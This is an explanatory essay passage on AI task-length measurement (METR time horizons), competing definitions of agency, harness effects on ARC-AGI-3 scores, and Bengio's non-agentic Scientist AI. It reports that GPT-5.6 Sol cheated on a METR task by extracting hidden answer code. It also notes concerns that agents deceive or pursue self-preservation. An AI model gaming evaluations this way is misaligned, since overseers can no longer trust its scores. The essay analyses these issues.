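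Nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn and the conversation lasted 20 turns, the table would have to cover 1,000^20, or 10^60, conversations, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. In 2007, Stuart Shieber defended the Turing test by arguing that such a table would be impossible to store. A machine of realistic size that passes the test has to produce its replies in some more compact way, which is good reason to think it intelligent.

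This is a good defence of behaviour as *evidence* of intelligence. But Block's argument was about what intelligence is, and it only requires that the machine be conceivable. Adding a memory limit to the definition preserves the sequence claim, but it concedes Block's point that intelligence depends on how a system produces its decisions as well as on how good they are.

The machine isn't intelligent by Chollet's definition, because its table is all prior knowledge and it learns nothing. Another answer is that the intelligence belongs to the programmers who wrote the table. Natural selection similarly produced the larva's short list of rules, but neither selection nor the larva understood the problem.

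### How long a task AI systems can complete

Researchers can't test AI systems in every computable environment, so they use samples of tasks. The best-known measure of how well these systems handle long tasks is the *time horizon*, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR first pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Then it gives an AI agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

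chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, and β describes how sharply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, the value of t at which it succeeds half the time. If h were 8 hours and β were 1, the agent would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a human 2 hours, so its 80% time horizon would be 2 hours.

The figure measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than humans at tasks they complete. METR excludes tasks that are long only because they repeat something short, such as solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

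Such tasks are sequences of decisions, and longer sequences give an agent more chances to fail. Suppose any error ruins the task and an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps. It will complete 69 steps about half the time. If it halves its error rate, it will complete about 138 steps equally often. Real agents can also notice and fix errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, attributes much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

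That paper gave OpenAI's o3 model a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR had too few tasks hard enough to show where the model would fail. When it released that version of its test in January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. In May it added a warning that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite".

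METR published a new version in November 2026 with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand, from The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The warning about 16 hours referred to the older set of tasks, but METR's researchers still emphasise the difficulty of measurement in their report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

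We can't infer from a long time horizon how many decisions an agent made. METR notes that agents often write in one go a program that a human would build step by step, so eight hours of human work may involve fewer choices for the agent. The agent may also pursue a different goal from the one METR intended. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. A system that finds the hidden answer may be making a good sequence of decisions if its goal is a high score.

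Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will replace human workers. He draws partly on METR's own list of what its original tasks left out. None involved other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few had serious consequences for a single mistake. The last omission is especially important for the sequence claim because a larva that settles in a bad place can't try again, whereas a programmer who breaks something can usually restore the old version.

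The November update includes some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument takes a single judgement rather than a long sequence of decisions, so the length of the task can't explain why they did worse.

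Success also varies with the type of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer, and found that horizons grew similarly but differed widely in length. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research.

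OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The 50% horizon for that work would therefore be a few hours at most rather than a week, though OpenAI chose and timed its tasks differently from METR. The success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks was 35%, 11 points lower. Success varied much more by type of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

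## Deciding which artificial systems are agents

Developers call all sorts of systems agents, from programs that play video games to language models that edit files. Even a thermostat meets the minimal definition of an agent, because it observes the temperature and turns the heating on or off accordingly. The definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook is no stricter. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) points out that the textbook counts as an agent anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors.

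The minimal definition was enough to show that the adult sea squirt makes decisions if the larva does. But if nearly every machine with a sensor is an agent, the word doesn't help us identify the machines that pursue goals, or those that would find another way to reach a goal if the usual one stopped working. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several stricter tests.

### Norms of its own

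Barandiaran and colleagues set three conditions for agency. An agent must produce and maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings, without needing an observer to define the boundary. It must actively change how it interacts with those surroundings. And it must do so according to norms that come from its own organisation, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

Some cases illustrate the three conditions for agency by failing to meet them. A gas in a container has no identity apart from the container. A person with Parkinson's disease produces their own tremors, but the tremors don't serve any of the person's norms. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions, because its swimming helps to keep it alive.

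An agent doesn't have to supply the energy for its actions. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with small movements of its wings. A sea squirt larva that swims up into a current and then drifts may be doing something similar. Barandiaran and colleagues apply their definition to one interaction at a time, so the kitten could be an agent when it crawls to its mother even though it isn't one while she warms it.

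On this account, life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that an artificial system could be an agent if it sustains itself in some other way, perhaps by maintaining its own habits. But they exclude systems that only optimise a function someone else has fixed, which rules out most current AI systems, however skilled.

A critic could say that the origin of a goal makes no difference to how a system pursues it. Natural selection, after all, shaped what the bacterium seeks. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that a bacterium falls apart if it fails to find food, whereas a chess program keeps running after it loses. That difference is real, but it matters more for understanding life than for predicting a machine's behaviour.

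### Goals or mechanism

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from prediction and follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can explain a system mechanically or by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. We can easily predict a falling stone's path with Newton's laws. Saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't help, because we would still have to explain the shape of its path.

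They turn this into a calculation. Let D be the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is a *device*, which maps inputs directly to outputs, averaged over the possible devices. Let G be its probability if the system is an agent pursuing a goal, averaged over the possible goals. If we start by considering the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

probability that the system is an agent = G / (G + D)

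Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device explanation, the triangle chose each move based on its last move and what was in front of it. Under the agent explanation, it tried to reach one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as likely under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was hundreds of millions of times more likely under the device explanation. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent.

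The result also depended on what the researchers assumed about agents. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It looked like a device if agents had to keep the same goal, but like an agent if they could occasionally switch goals. The only goals on the list were the four balloons, so a triangle that followed the walls could not count as an agent whose goal was to stay near the walls.

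### Would it have acted differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. They argue that we can't identify agents only from what they actually do. In their example, a rock that happens to be the right size blocks a pipe, just as something trying to stop the water would. But the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

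They explain how to test this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it heads left.

Now suppose we make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time. Heading left is now the better choice, because the mouse will usually end up on the right. We give it enough trials to discover this. It passes the test if it starts heading left and fails if it keeps heading right, although both kinds of mouse would have behaved the same way before the change. The change has to last for many trials, because a mouse that learns only from earlier trials can't respond to a change in a single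 one.

A thermostat alone does not qualify as an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the device on in a cold room. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say much the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The finished policy no longer changes, but the training process would have produced a different one in a different environment.

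They consider this an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Counting the creator's influence can also make the test too easy to pass. The designers of a corkscrew would have made it differently if corks had been different, but that is a fact about the designers and hardly makes the corkscrew more of an agent. For a system already released, it is more informative to ask what it would do without further help from its makers.

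### Learning from consequences

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning (from examples with the right answers attached) are not. Both learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs, which is enough for agency by the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria, but Butlin thinks more is needed. A supervised system only learns to give better outputs to individual inputs, whereas in reinforcement learning an output can also be valuable because of the inputs it leads to later.

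This test connects agency with sequences of decisions more closely than the others do. A program learning to drive may find that slowing down now gives it a better view of the junction, whereas a program that labels photographs never benefits from the effect of one label on the next photograph. But the test could give different verdicts on two programs that behave identically, if one learned by practice and the other by copying it. That distinction is reasonable for explaining why a system acts as it does, but less useful for deciding whether an unfamiliar system needs watching.

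*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent by an internal property, the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. A program that searches ahead before it moves has this ability, and so comes closer to acting for reasons than one that has only learned which moves tend to work. Another approach is to compare systems on several scales, such as how far ahead they plan and how much they do without supervision, instead of classifying each one as an agent or not.

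### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

The tests disagree partly because the people who wrote them wanted different things. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no test could avoid such choices. They start from a four-part version of Barandiaran's definition and argue that applying any part requires first making a decision that the system itself doesn't settle. They call the whole set of decisions a *reference frame*.

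We have to decide where the system ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which we could treat as part of the person or part of the surroundings. We also have to decide which variables to include when we ask what caused an action, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on this choice.

We also have to decide which goals are meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C perfectly fits the goal of keeping the room at 20°C. In fact, any behaviour is consistent with a reward that is always zero, since nothing the system does could be a mistake. Finally, we have to decide what counts as adapting. A policy that gives different outputs to different inputs adapts in one sense, but in another sense it never changes, because the same input always gets the same output.

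Barandiaran and colleagues had already argued that if every agent needs an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, the observer needs another observer, and so on without end. They think living things avoid this regress by maintaining their own boundaries. But an observer doesn't have to be an agent, since a simple computer program could carry out Orseau's calculation. Barandiaran and colleagues also admit that part of their definition often depends on how a scientist chooses to model the system.

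Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and say that a formal proof is still to come. Even if they are right, some answers can still be better than others. The speed of a train depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but people who agree on where to measure from will agree on the speed. Similarly, people can usefully disagree about whether a system is an agent once they have said what they include in the system and what they want to predict.

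### Six systems compared

The table applies four of the tests to six systems. Orseau, Kenton and their colleagues judged the thermostat themselves, but most of the other verdicts are inferences from the definitions. The chess program learned by playing against itself and chooses each move by searching ahead. The column on changed effects leaves out whatever created the system.

| | Has norms of its own (Barandiaran) | Goals predict it better (Orseau) | Adapts if its actions have different effects (Kenton) | Learned from consequences (Butlin) |
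|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thermostat** | No | Borderline | No | No |
| **Sea squirt larva** | Yes | Borderline | Not shown | Not shown |
| **Adult sea squirt** | Yes | Borderline | Not shown | Not shown |
| **Chess program** | No | Yes | Yes, if told the new rules | Yes |
| **Language model answering once** | No | Unclear | Disputed | Depends on training |
| **Same model in a loop with tools and memory** | No | Yes | Yes, within a task | Depends on training |

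Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case because a rule, "start heating if the room is too cold", explains its behavior about as simply as a goal, "keep the room near the chosen temperature".

The larva raises a similar problem. We can predict much of its swimming from a few rules, such as swimming up when young and down when older. Assuming that it has the goal of reaching a good site may be more useful for predicting where it settles. Larvae can respond less to a repeated stimulus, but this doesn't show that they adapt to the effects of their own actions. If swimming down began to take larvae to places where adults starved, natural selection would probably change the rule over many generations. The larva and natural selection together would then be an agent in Kenton's broader sense, but this has the same drawback as it did for the corkscrew.

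As a living thing, the adult sea squirt meets Barandiaran's conditions, but it is uncertain whether all of its responses count as actions. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open the status of reflexes, which can help an animal even if they work independently of the rest of its body. The adult's crossed response and squirt are reflexes, though they involve its brain. To apply Kenton's test, researchers could set off a jet of water whenever the animal closed a siphon, and see whether it learned to keep the siphon open. An experiment like the one in which sea anemones learned to retract at a light would not be enough, because the anemones received the shocks whatever they did.

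If we change how the bishop moves and enter the new rule into the chess program, its search will immediately find different moves. But its evaluation of positions was learned from the old game, so it will probably play badly at first. A program with only a frozen network and no search would not adapt at all.

The language model that answers once is the most disputed case. Suppose we ask it which of two roads a friend should take, and add that the friend always does the opposite of what it recommends. A capable model may well recommend the worse road. Kenton and colleagues accept that we can tell a human in words that an action now has different effects, and it seems natural to allow this for a language model too. But we could also treat the added sentence as another input to a fixed policy. Abel and colleagues describe this choice between interpretations, which the experiment can't settle.

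Goals are also hard to identify from a single answer. Orseau and colleagues point out that it is very natural to describe the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, in terms of goals, even when it reacts to each position without searching ahead. Saying that it wants to win is much easier than listing all its weights. With a language model, though, "it writes what a person would write" may predict a single answer just as well as "it wants to be helpful."

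A loop changes the situation because the model now receives the results of its actions. If a command fails, it can try another, and we can predict much of what it will do from the goal of making the program work. The loop doesn't affect Butlin's verdict, which depends on how the model learned. It also doesn't satisfy Barandiaran's conditions, as long as the task comes from a user and the system does nothing to keep itself in existence.

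### The model or the model plus its software?

A language model in a loop needs other software to pass it observations, carry out its actions and control what it can remember. Developers call this software a *harness*. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026) defines an agent as a combination of a language model, the context it receives and its tools. The agent's next action depends on its goal, tools and context, so we can't predict it from the model alone. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of Kenton's definition and treats people, agents and their environment as one interacting system.

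The harness mattered a great deal in ARC-AGI-3, the latest of the benchmarks that François Chollet began, though in many tests researchers credit the score to the model alone. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, infer the goal, learn how the game works and plan a sequence of actions. Humans can solve all the games. The score takes into account how many actions the player needs compared with humans.

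*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

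Those are Astra's best scores with each harness, at different levels of reasoning effort. With both at the highest level, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the gap is almost as large when the effort is the same. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. It also reports that many articles, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the Standard harness.

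OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI sells the software it recommends for this, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

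The Provider Adapter mostly lets the model use what it has already worked out, so the harness should not be credited with solving the games. Similarly, a person who forgot their plans after every chess move would play badly, but if their memory were restored, they would still be the one choosing the moves.

Other harnesses contribute more. The Decoder reports that a hand-built harness helped Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on a game its builders knew, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the skill in the first game must have come from the people who built the harness. Testing a harness on games its designers have never seen is one way to distinguish general help from help with a particular game. Astra's 99.9% was on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, which suggests that the help was general.

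ARC-AGI-3 also provides some evidence for Kenton's test. A player has to discover what its actions do in each new game, and a policy that ignored their effects would fail in most of them. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, without retraining between games. In its notes, Astra recorded the rules of the games and planned several moves ahead, which is hard to reconcile with Sutton's view that language models have no world models. ARC Prize says the games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals, so they don't show how Astra would cope with a world that keeps changing. A closer version of Kenton's test would be to change what a button does mid-game and see how soon the system noticed.

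Astra extended its own boundary when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat, predict where the patrols would go, and compare its predictions with what happened. We could count these programs as tools the agent made or as new parts of the agent, as we could with Bohr's stick.

The best boundary depends on what we want to know. Holding the harness constant makes sense for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize does this with the Standard one. To find out what a company's product might do to someone's computer, we need to test the model with the memory, tools and permissions it will have in use. ARC Prize now reports results with both harnesses, labeled separately.

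### A capable system without goals

If the surrounding software can make a model more of an agent, developers might also be able to build highly capable systems that are less agentic. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes one such system, a *Scientist AI* that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. They worry that AI agents may deceive people or pursue goals nobody gave them, such as self-preservation, and they cite experiments in which this has begun to happen. Researchers could use a Scientist AI to speed up their work, including on AI safety, and it could also serve as a guardrail against AI agents that others build.

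A system that only answers questions still affects the world if people follow its answers. A doctor who acts on a prediction, for example, changes what happens to the patient. But a thermometer also affects a room if someone reads it and turns on the heating, and we don't usually call the thermometer an agent. Kenton and colleagues provide a way to distinguish agents from systems like the thermometer. A system's influence is directed if it would have given different answers had those answers led to different results. Otherwise, its influence is only incidental.

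A forecast that changes what it predicts is harder to deal with. Suppose a system publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If the forecast is 5%, customers leave their money in the bank and the chance of failure is 5%. If the forecast is 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance of failure is 99%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so optimizing only for accuracy does not rule out the disastrous one.

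Training could make this worse. A common score for a forecast is its squared error, so lower scores are better. The expected score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 if the system forecasts 5%, and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 if it forecasts 99%. Developers who train the system on what happens after each forecast is public will therefore reward it for causing bank runs. The system would have learned to steer the world towards predictable outcomes, although nobody gave it a goal for banks. By Kenton's test, the system and its training process would together be an agent.

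Developers could avoid this reward by training the system only on outcomes that its forecasts could not have influenced, such as historical ones. It would then predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. For the bank, this gives the harmless forecast of 5%. But such forecasts are not always useful. If thousands of drivers read that a road will be empty and take it, the forecast will be wrong.

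Even a system trained in this way can become part of an agent. A scientist might ask it which experiment is most likely to lead to a cure, run that experiment, report the result and ask again. The scientist supplies the goal, but the scientist and the system together make a sequence of decisions. If a short program replaced the scientist and ran each suggested experiment automatically, the combination would be much like the language model in a loop. The proposal therefore depends on controlling what people connect to the system as well as on how they train it.

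Suppose the guardrail blocks any action by another AI system that the Scientist AI gives more than a 1% chance of causing serious harm. The Scientist AI only estimates probabilities, but through that connection its estimates determine what the other system can do. People still have to choose the 1% limit and define serious harm. They would also need to check that the estimates don't depend on how the guardrail will use them, for example by comparing the estimates for the same action with the guardrail on and off.
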